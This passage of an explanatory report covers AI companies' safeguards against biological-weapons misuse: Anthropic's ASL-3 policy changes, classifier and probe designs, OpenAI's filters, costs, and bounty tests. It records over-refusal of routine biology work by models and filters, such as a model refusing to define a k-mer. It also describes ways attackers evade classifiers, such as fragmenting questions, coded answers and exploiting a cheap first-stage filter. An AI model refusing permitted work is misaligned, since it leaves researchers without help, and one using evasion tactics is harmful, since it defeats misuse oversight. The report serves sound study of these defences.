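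The cap helps mainly by giving Anthropic's security systems time to notice unusual traffic and block it, so the delay is of little use without monitoring. Thieves can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would reduce the 11.6 days to 2.9. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

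In May 2025, Anthropic's limits on data leaving its systems were still preliminary. The company expected to tighten them over time until undetected theft of the model weights became very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken through most of its other defenses. The limits were already useful because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, and why, before it could restrict the flow. Anthropic also regards them as preparation in case it one day has to disconnect the weights from outside networks entirely.

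### The security standard changed eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and declared that it had met the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covered. The previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

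The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading, because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no hacking skills who can request access would count as a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the sales department would count as a basic one. Excluding sophisticated insiders meant that the standard no longer had to stop the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

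Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and explained it in the policy's changelog. The biological danger it was concerned about involves many people using an unprotected model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by tricking Claude into ignoring its safeguards than through theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal the weights. The same security standard applies to models that can automate a junior AI researcher's work, and for those models Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

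Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees the exclusion covered, and "systems that process model weights" could describe much of what its technical staff use. Organized criminals, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop a dishonest engineer may also struggle to stop a hacker using an engineer's account. Two-person authorization offers some protection against both. Anthropic promised to keep improving its protections against sophisticated insiders, although the standard no longer required them.

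The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had weakened the old standard because it could not meet it. That standard applied until 14 May, so if the company already knew by then that it couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4, it needed either security that met the old wording or temporary measures that were just as good. It may have had one or the other. No public evidence shows a violation, but one can't be ruled out because Anthropic has not disclosed when it reached its conclusion about Opus 4 or how its security compared with the earlier requirements.

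Another complaint was that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not fully done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is correct, but the original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds, and Anthropic wrote in the current policy only that details of the ASL-4 protections for CBRN weapons would follow.

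Anthropic had dropped the commitment openly in the March 2025 changelog, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neatly grouped levels. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic can't change the policy at any time, since the board has to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Revisions do go through this procedure and leave a public record, but everyone with a say in them belongs to the company or to a body it set up.

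### Anthropic as its own judge

The deployment half of ASL-3 has several parts:

- classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a bug bounty, which pays people who find ways around the classifiers
- outside firms that search forums and black markets for such methods
- rapid repairs when someone finds one
- exemptions for vetted users with a legitimate need

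The policy required these measures to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets that phrase as requiring the company to identify the most likely ways for AI to help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in their way. Anthropic acknowledged that the phrase could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against unlikely dangers too or stop every attempt, but rejected that reading because the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits.

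The choice is defensible, since no filter stops everything and requiring perfection would keep every capable model off the market. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the stricter reading beside its own. But the company wrote the standard, chose the more lenient interpretation and then concluded that it had passed. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. As Perrigo points out, no regulator checked the result, and a company that broke such a policy risked only its reputation. California's SB 53, which includes fines, came months later.

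### Cost and later use

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had put ASL-3 in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no figure. On the security side, the known burdens are the time of about one employee in twenty and any delay from approvals and extra reviews. The company warned that higher levels might be impossible to reach alone, and noted that RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". That warning appeared in the announcement of a looser policy, which gave Anthropic a reason to stress the difficulty of the next steps but no obvious reason to understate the burden of ASL-3.

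If the protections cost little, activating them is weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for safety. A low cost also undercuts the excuse that a company can't afford such protections when its rivals don't have them, at least at this level of danger.

When it released Opus 4, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Outsiders would have learned of a change in the model's official level, but probably would not have noticed if the company had raised an outbound data limit or granted more exceptions to its internal controls.

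Anthropic extended ASL-3 to later models. It released Claude Opus 4.6 under both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3 in early 2026. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) identifies Sonnet 4 as the most capable model with only the ordinary protections, so every stronger model the company had by then was under ASL-3. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026, with broader restrictions on biology. By October, even Anthropic's small, fast model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the larger Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

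## How classifiers against biological weapons misuse work

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. A misuse classifier is a separate model or probe that checks prompts and answers and blocks those that would help with a specific harm, so someone who has tricked the main model still has to get the answer past the classifier. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections rely on classifiers like these.

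The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a beginner trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. If a jailbreak had a 60 percent chance of producing a full answer at each of ten steps, the beginner would get all ten answers only 0.6 percent of the time. Real attackers can retry, so they would do better, but an unreliable jailbreak is still far less useful to them than one that nearly always works.

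### Rules, examples and two classifiers

Anthropic's original design, announced in February 2025, starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what users may and may not get from the model. The version for chemical weapons forbids topics such as buying restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production, and allows topics such as common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are fine but recipes for mustard gas are not. Without the allowed list, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

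Next, Anthropic turns the rules into training examples. A version of Claude without refusal training writes prompts on all the topics the rules cover, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks, including some that stretch over several messages. Anthropic adds harmless prompts from contractors so that the classifiers block fewer harmless requests by mistake. If a new danger turns up, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

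Anthropic uses the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt and also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the estimate could start at 0.05 while the answer covers general chemistry, rise to 0.2 when it mentions a toxin, and reach 0.6 when it starts to explain how to extract the toxin, at which point the system would stop the answer. Classifying only complete answers would be easier, but users would wait longer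 to see them.

To train the classifier to make these early predictions, Anthropic labels every partial answer according to how the complete answer turns out. Later in training, the classifier's score at each token is increasingly based on its highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in practice, where a single high estimate permanently stops the answer.

A classifier's protection also depends on the software around it. During a test in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system, a bug let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

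Anthropic chose the two thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. A company that wanted fewer customer complaints could quietly weaken its protection by raising the thresholds.

### Checking the prompt and the answer together

Attackers could exploit the fact that each classifier received only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways of doing this. An attacker can scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless text, such as a computer program, and ask the model to put them together. The input classifier then does not flag it. An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer, for instance by renaming chemicals as food flavorings. The output classifier cannot identify what the flavorings stand for because it does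 not receive the prompt.

Such attacks tend to make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly without an attack, but only 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with another. The difference between the two attacks concerned Anthropic because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The January 2026 design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then, every few tokens, checks the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic didn't have to train a new model for this, because its existing input classifier did the job well. But checking answers now took a larger model, which made the system about 50 percent more expensive to run than the original pair of classifiers.

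### A cheap filter in front of an expensive classifier

Almost all traffic is harmless, so Anthropic saved money by putting a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable at this stage, because the system blocks an exchange only if the expensive classifier also flags it.

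Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the expected cost of this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade:

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ is the compute that the first classifier uses, *c*₂ is the larger amount that the second uses, and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first passes on to the second. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total.

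In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and passed about 10 percent of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used about 43 percent as much compute (0.33 + 0.10) as running the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77 percent of that compute, so most further savings had to come from making it more efficient.

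A cascade also gives attackers a weaker target, because a prompt that looks harmless to the first classifier, which uses less compute, never reaches the second. Anthropic tried to limit this risk by setting the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own tests.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses another model's internal computation. When a language model processes a token, it produces thousands of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

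*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

The *a*'s are the activations, and the *w*'s (the weights) and *b* are numbers that the probe learns in training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of harm of about 82 percent. Real probes work the same way with far more activations. Anthropic's uses those from every layer of the model it monitors.

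Probes add little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that judges unfinished answers is hard to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations began with the same harmless question about fermentation and only one turned to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent probability of harm for their shared opening. Anthropic instead gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless and react when the dangerous part arrives. Anthropic also averages the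 probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

In the final version of the 2026 system, a probe replaces the first-stage classifier and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 units. This matches the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

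When the probe passes an exchange to the more compute-intensive classifier, the system combines their scores. It weights the probe's score at 55 percent and the classifier's at 45 percent, before converting to probabilities. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment" alongside the normal service.

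### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI introduced its system on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. This was the first release OpenAI treated as crossing its threshold for biological risk. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model was that dangerous and called the decision a precaution.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sorts biological content into three categories:

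- **Weaponization** has almost no legitimate use. An example is evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.
- **High-risk dual use** covers any substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying something that replicates itself, such as a virus. Vaccine research can fall into this category.
- **Low-risk dual use** covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do lab work.

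OpenAI trained the model to refuse the first category and to give no detailed, practical help with the second. Two automated checks also run on all of the product's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast topic filter determines whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, decides which category it belongs to and whether the user may see it.

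OpenAI's first step filters conversations by subject, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. An ordinary question about cell division should therefore go to OpenAI's monitor, but Anthropic's probe should let most such questions through. An attacker might find it harder to hide a conversation's subject than its purpose, but OpenAI's filter sends more harmless biology questions to the slower monitor.

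OpenAI published the recall and precision of each check. Recall is the share of relevant content that the check catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Check | What it should catch | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Low precision does little harm in the topic filter, because sending a harmless conversation to the monitor uses only some computing time. In the monitor, low precision leads to false refusals. Low recall is dangerous in both, because if either one misses a harmful conversation, the user gets the answer unless the model itself refuses.

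The two recall figures come from different tests, so multiplying them doesn't show that the system catches 80 percent of dangerous content. OpenAI tested the topic filter on content resembling ordinary traffic and the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. The monitor should therefore do better on typical requests.

OpenAI also uses software and human specialists to find users who seem to be working on a biological weapon, ban them and try to stop them from returning under another name. In extreme cases the company may contact the police. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives reviewers time to act even if the company fails to block some answers. To test this process, it sent two days of traffic from its hired attackers through it, and the reviewers banned every account that had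 been active.

In August 2025 OpenAI used the same filter and monitor for GPT-5. It did not retest them, so the recall figures in the GPT-5 system card come from ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 was the first model above the biological threshold that OpenAI offered to outside developers for use in their own products. This complicated account review, because one developer's account can carry the traffic of thousands of people. OpenAI therefore gave developers a way to label each user's requests. If dangerous requests repeatedly come from an account and the developer then refuses to use the labels, OpenAI may cut off the developer's access.

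### What other companies have disclosed

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, is the safety report whose absence Fortune (2025) had noted in July. It says that the company had put "narrow, topically-focused filters" on all its products to stop help with the critical steps toward biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't say how they work or how much they miss, or whether they were already running when xAI launched the model in July. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticized xAI for not explaining what it meant by "filters".

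In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave a miss rate for the prompt filter, based on the company's own set of single-message requests. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that the filter refuses almost all "direct requests" for restricted knowledge, a claim that does not cover disguised requests. By September 2026, according to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company was also monitoring for misuse across a user's sessions.

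Google DeepMind said little about its biological safeguards at first. According to the same forum post, the company hadn't even said that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. Google DeepMind's November report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), explains that the company initially couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached its biological threshold, but further analysis found that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the threshold either, but the company kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

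Google has been much more open about its protection against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that the company now uses in Gemini. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is very low and treats it as an attack if the score is very high. A language model classifies the cases in between, which are less than a tenth of the total.

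Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss one dangerous paragraph in a hundred pages of harmless text, so one of their designs uses only the highest-scoring tokens. They expect many of their findings to apply to other dangers, but they tested the probes mainly on cyberattacks, so the paper is not evidence of how Google DeepMind handles biological misuse.

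Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and that Meta added several layers of protection. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says Meta relied on the same protections for a later version.

| Company | Biological safeguards in place | Model |
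|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent |
| xAI | By August 2025 | Grok 4 |
| Google DeepMind | By November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | April 2026 | Muse Spark |

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the same four companies that lacked a safety framework, appear to have disclosed nothing comparable, though it is hard to be sure.

Three competing companies had biological safeguards within about three months of each other, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that standards fall as competition grows. They may not have been copying one another, since their models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time and OpenAI's framework already required safeguards at this level. xAI disclosed its filters in the same month that its duties under the EU's code of practice began.

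### Why the scope is narrow

These classifiers cover a small part of the possible misuse of AI models. In its August 2025 report, xAI describes special filters for biological and chemical weapons but relies on Grok's ordinary refusals for cyberattacks. It argues that governments already restrict the important information and materials for nuclear and radiological weapons.

The classifiers' scope is narrow partly because dangerous biology closely resembles useful biology. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may both ask how to grow a virus, and a classifier sees only the text of their requests. Each additional topic a company blocks also stops more legitimate work. Some companies therefore check who the user is. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes a biology model available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

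Patient or skilled attackers can also exploit the narrow scope by splitting a project into questions that are harmless individually and asking them in separate conversations. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't connect these questions, so companies also need to review accounts. Trained scientists are especially hard to detect because their questions resemble normal research. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

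### Why classifiers can't protect downloaded models

A classifier works only if the company controls the computers that run the model. Every prompt and answer then passes through the company's system, which can block them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer and can leave the classifier out. A probe is just as easy to leave out, because although it uses the model's activations, it is separate software and the model works without it.

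The developer of an open-weight model can still run classifiers on its own website, but they cover only use of the model there. A safeguard meant to cover every copy has to be built into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training is also built into the weights, but users can often undo it with some further training.

Meta could add safeguards external to the Muse Spark model because it offered the model through its own Meta AI service. Anyone could run Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, without such safeguards because Meta had published its weights.

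## What the biological classifiers cost

A misuse classifier uses computing power on every exchange and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures on both problems. Between 2025 and 2026, the extra computing power needed fell to almost nothing, but biologists found that the company's best model would no longer do most of their work.

### Compute

Sharma and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's first published classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model they protected. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2026 system adds about 1 percent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built that system, use a different scale, on which the previous generation of classifiers costs 100. If the previous generation added 23.7 percent, their other figures convert like this:

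| System | Cost on the paper's scale | Implied addition to the model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last row rounds to Anthropic's 1 percent, so the two sets of figures are consistent, but this is partly luck because they come from different models. The 23.7 percent is for classifiers used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 1 percent is for traffic to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 costs more to run, so the same classifier would make up a smaller share of its cost.

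The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the table. Compared with the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would spend around $10 million on classifiers instead of $237 million. Part of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since a newer second-stage classifier and better software cut the cost to a third on their own.

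### Why the refusal rates don't compare

Anthropic describes the 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give a rate of 0.073 percent for their version of the previous generation, which would make the drop only 32 percent. The three rates measure different things:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
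| System | First published | Previous generation, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 2026 production system |
| What counts | Refusals beyond those of the unguarded model | All refusals by the classifiers | All flags by the classifiers |
| Share of | Conversations | Queries | Queries |
| Topics | Chemical weapons | CBRN | CBRN |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | First week after deployment | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

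The most important difference between the figures is that one counts conversations and the other counts queries, which could account for the whole gap. If every exchange had a 0.05 percent chance of being blocked, a conversation of eight exchanges would have about a 0.4 percent chance. The 0.38 percent figure is also rough, because it represents only about 19 conversations.

The refusal rate also depends on the range of topics covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to a broader set of rules covering all CBRN weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack, refused about 44 percent, too much for any company to impose on its customers.

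The 0.05 percent flag rate comes from the shadow deployment, so those flags didn't block any answers. It is slightly higher than the rates for the exchange classifier (0.038 percent) and the cascade (0.036 percent). The last round of improvements made the system much cheaper to run, but there is no sign that it reduced refusals.

### Nearly everyone blocked is innocent

Suppose 10 million people each have ten exchanges with a model in a day, 20 of them want to build a weapon, and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges. Each innocent user then has about a 0.5 percent chance of being blocked at least once that day, so the classifier blocks roughly 50,000 innocent people. Even if it catches all 20 attackers, they make up about one in 2,500 of the people it blocks. With a tenth of that error rate, it would still block about 250 innocent people for every attacker.

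Twenty attackers a day may well be an overestimate. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts only five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report on scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. The company may have missed or not published others, but it would take tens of thousands of attackers to change the result.

A block is therefore very weak evidence against a user. A company that banned or reported everyone its classifier blocked would mostly punish students, patients and scientists, so it has to pay people to review accounts before it acts.

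### The burden on biologists

The average false refusal rate across all traffic can be much lower than the rate for biologists. If biology made up 1 percent of exchanges and accounted for all the false refusals, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean a 5 percent rate for biologists. The problem is worse for agents, because one refusal can stop a whole task. If each step had a 5 percent risk of being blocked, an agent would get through a 20-step analysis without a block only 36 percent of the time.

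*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 biology tasks written by 14 specialists. Of these, 61 are routine tasks that come from published research but contain words that might trigger a filter. In one, the user requests small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The other 46 tasks have a danger hidden in the attached data. In one of these, the user wants help producing a protein, and the agent has to examine the sequence file to discover that the protein is toxic.

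The researchers ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 combinations of model and harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on tasks with concealed dangers. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones, and Anthropic's Opus models refused the most of both.

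Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could reason about the task. Filters blocked 40 percent of routine tasks with GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4 percent. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology behind it.

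These rates don't apply to everyday biology, because the specialists chose routine tasks that sound risky, and a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them. The dangerous tasks were unusually hard for filters because they were worded to look innocent. Many of the researchers also work for American Wetware and LatchBio, which have a stake in using AI for biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, as saying that his "daily experience is one of frustration".

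Using its own test, BioTIER, the biosecurity organization SecureBio found a much smaller problem. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that most generally available models rarely refuse legitimate science, and that the more cautious models' mistakes cluster around topics that border on dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam model responded as expected to 97.2 percent of the test's 144 harmless prompts, and the other models to between 97.7 and 100 percent. Both findings can be true, since a plain question about harmless biology is a much easier case than a long task full of pathogen names and genetic sequences.

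Some refusals are hard to defend. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher recalls that Claude Opus once refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence, and a basic concept in the field). That same week, it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

### Blocking most of biology to release a model sooner

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's June announcement of its new top models, says Anthropic widened these restrictions because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at practical scientific work. Fable 5, the version for the general public, redirected most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

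This fallback is milder than a refusal because users still get an answer, along with a notice that a different model wrote it. Anthropic reported that fallbacks affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, a figure that also counts those triggered by its filters against hacking and against copying the model's abilities. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke among users and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

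In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results and discuss symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

Anthropic had started with such a broad filter because refining it first would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". It avoided most of that delay by accepting that its product would be less useful to the biologists among its customers. The 2013 race model doesn't include this option, because in it safety always reduces speed.

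Anthropic badly wanted biologists as customers. Newsio's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025), a repost of a CNBC article, quotes the company's head of biology, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who wanted Claude to handle a "meaningful percentage" of life-science work worldwide, as it already did with coding. Eight months later, Anthropic kept its best public model from being used for most of that work. This is probably the largest commercial sacrifice connected with the classifiers, although biologists could still pay for the Opus models.

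### Access for vetted researchers

A company can recover some of these customers by checking who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards for approved professionals and leaves the other safeguards in place. The program had only just enrolled its first participants in August 2026, when Anthropic announced discounts for academic labs in *Expanding support for scientists*. Biology and chemistry researchers outside the program could use the discounts only on Opus models.

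By September the program covered Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic at first limited access to a set of US organizations and planned to add international partners. The announcement gives no criteria for approval. Researchers can now apply through the program to use the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI likewise reserves its biology model for vetted partners, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter. Vetting spares approved scientists many of the false refusals they would get from a filter that treats everyone alike, but someone has to check the applications, and researchers without a recognized institution may struggle to qualify.

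Anthropic's customers also gave up some privacy. From June, the company kept all business traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. After customers complained, it let eligible ones use Fable 5.1 without having their traffic kept while it prepared a system that stores the data on customers' own cloud servers.

### Costs that remain private

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many people work on its classifiers. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all from the company, but doesn't report how much time each spent. The first bounty program paid out $95,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. There are no public figures on how many customers left after a refusal, or how long any release was held until a classifier was ready. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much computing its topic filter and reasoning monitor use.

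Outsiders can measure refusals by sending prompts, as Wintermute and colleagues did, but they have to rely on what a company says about its computing costs. They also can't easily tell whether refusals fell because a classifier became more accurate or because the company decided to let more through. Anthropic says it verified that its August classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it didn't publish the share caught.

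### What cheaper classifiers imply

By late 2026, running a classifier is fairly weak evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety, because the extra computing required has fallen from about a quarter to a hundredth. Funding the research behind that reduction is stronger evidence. It resembles what Quek calls a reducible cost, because a company earns the money back only if it keeps running classifiers.

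Rivals can also copy a cheap classifier more easily. Anthropic has published the basic design, and any developer can train a probe on its own model. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* finds that nearly all refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 come from the model's own reasoning about a task rather than from a classifier, with no loss of performance on LatchBio's other biology tests.

Copying Anthropic's classifiers still takes work, because the company kept some details secret for security and the free alternatives are poor. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six of these alternatives on 73 tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, but it also refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks and labeled an Ebola test as "Code Interpreter Abuse". A company that wants a better classifier needs biologists, training data and people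 to attack the system, and the fall in computing costs did not make these cheaper.

Competition now mainly affects how much the filters block. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts, notes that developers openly compete to advertise lower false-refusal rates, though no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. Open-weight models add to the pressure. The researcher at bede.im and a colleague asked several models about a method for removing human cells' DNA from patient samples so that microbes are easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An open-weight model from DeepSeek wrote a full report in three and a half minutes for five cents, and the colleague, a molecular biologist, graded it above the one from Claude Opus 5. This was only one question graded by one person, but a biologist who gets results like that has little reason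 to apply for vetted access.

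## How well the biological classifiers work

A classifier could block every dangerous answer and still not prevent an attack, because the answers might have been little help or the attacker might get them from another company's model. Researchers have published plenty of evidence on whether people can bypass the classifiers, but they know much less about whether blocking the answers makes an attack less likely.

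### Attempts to break Anthropic's classifiers

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by computer. These worked 86 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. A test like this covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of, so Anthropic also paid people to find new ones.

The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. The 183 who actively took part spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required nearly full detail, nobody got more than six. But this prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, so the result is little evidence about how well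 a filter that customers would tolerate would work.

A public challenge in February 2025 went less well. It had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past the first. Nobody got the model to answer all eight for the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers it put into service that May were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be easier to break.

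Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later compared four systems, again with eight questions. They called a vulnerability high-risk if it produced more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

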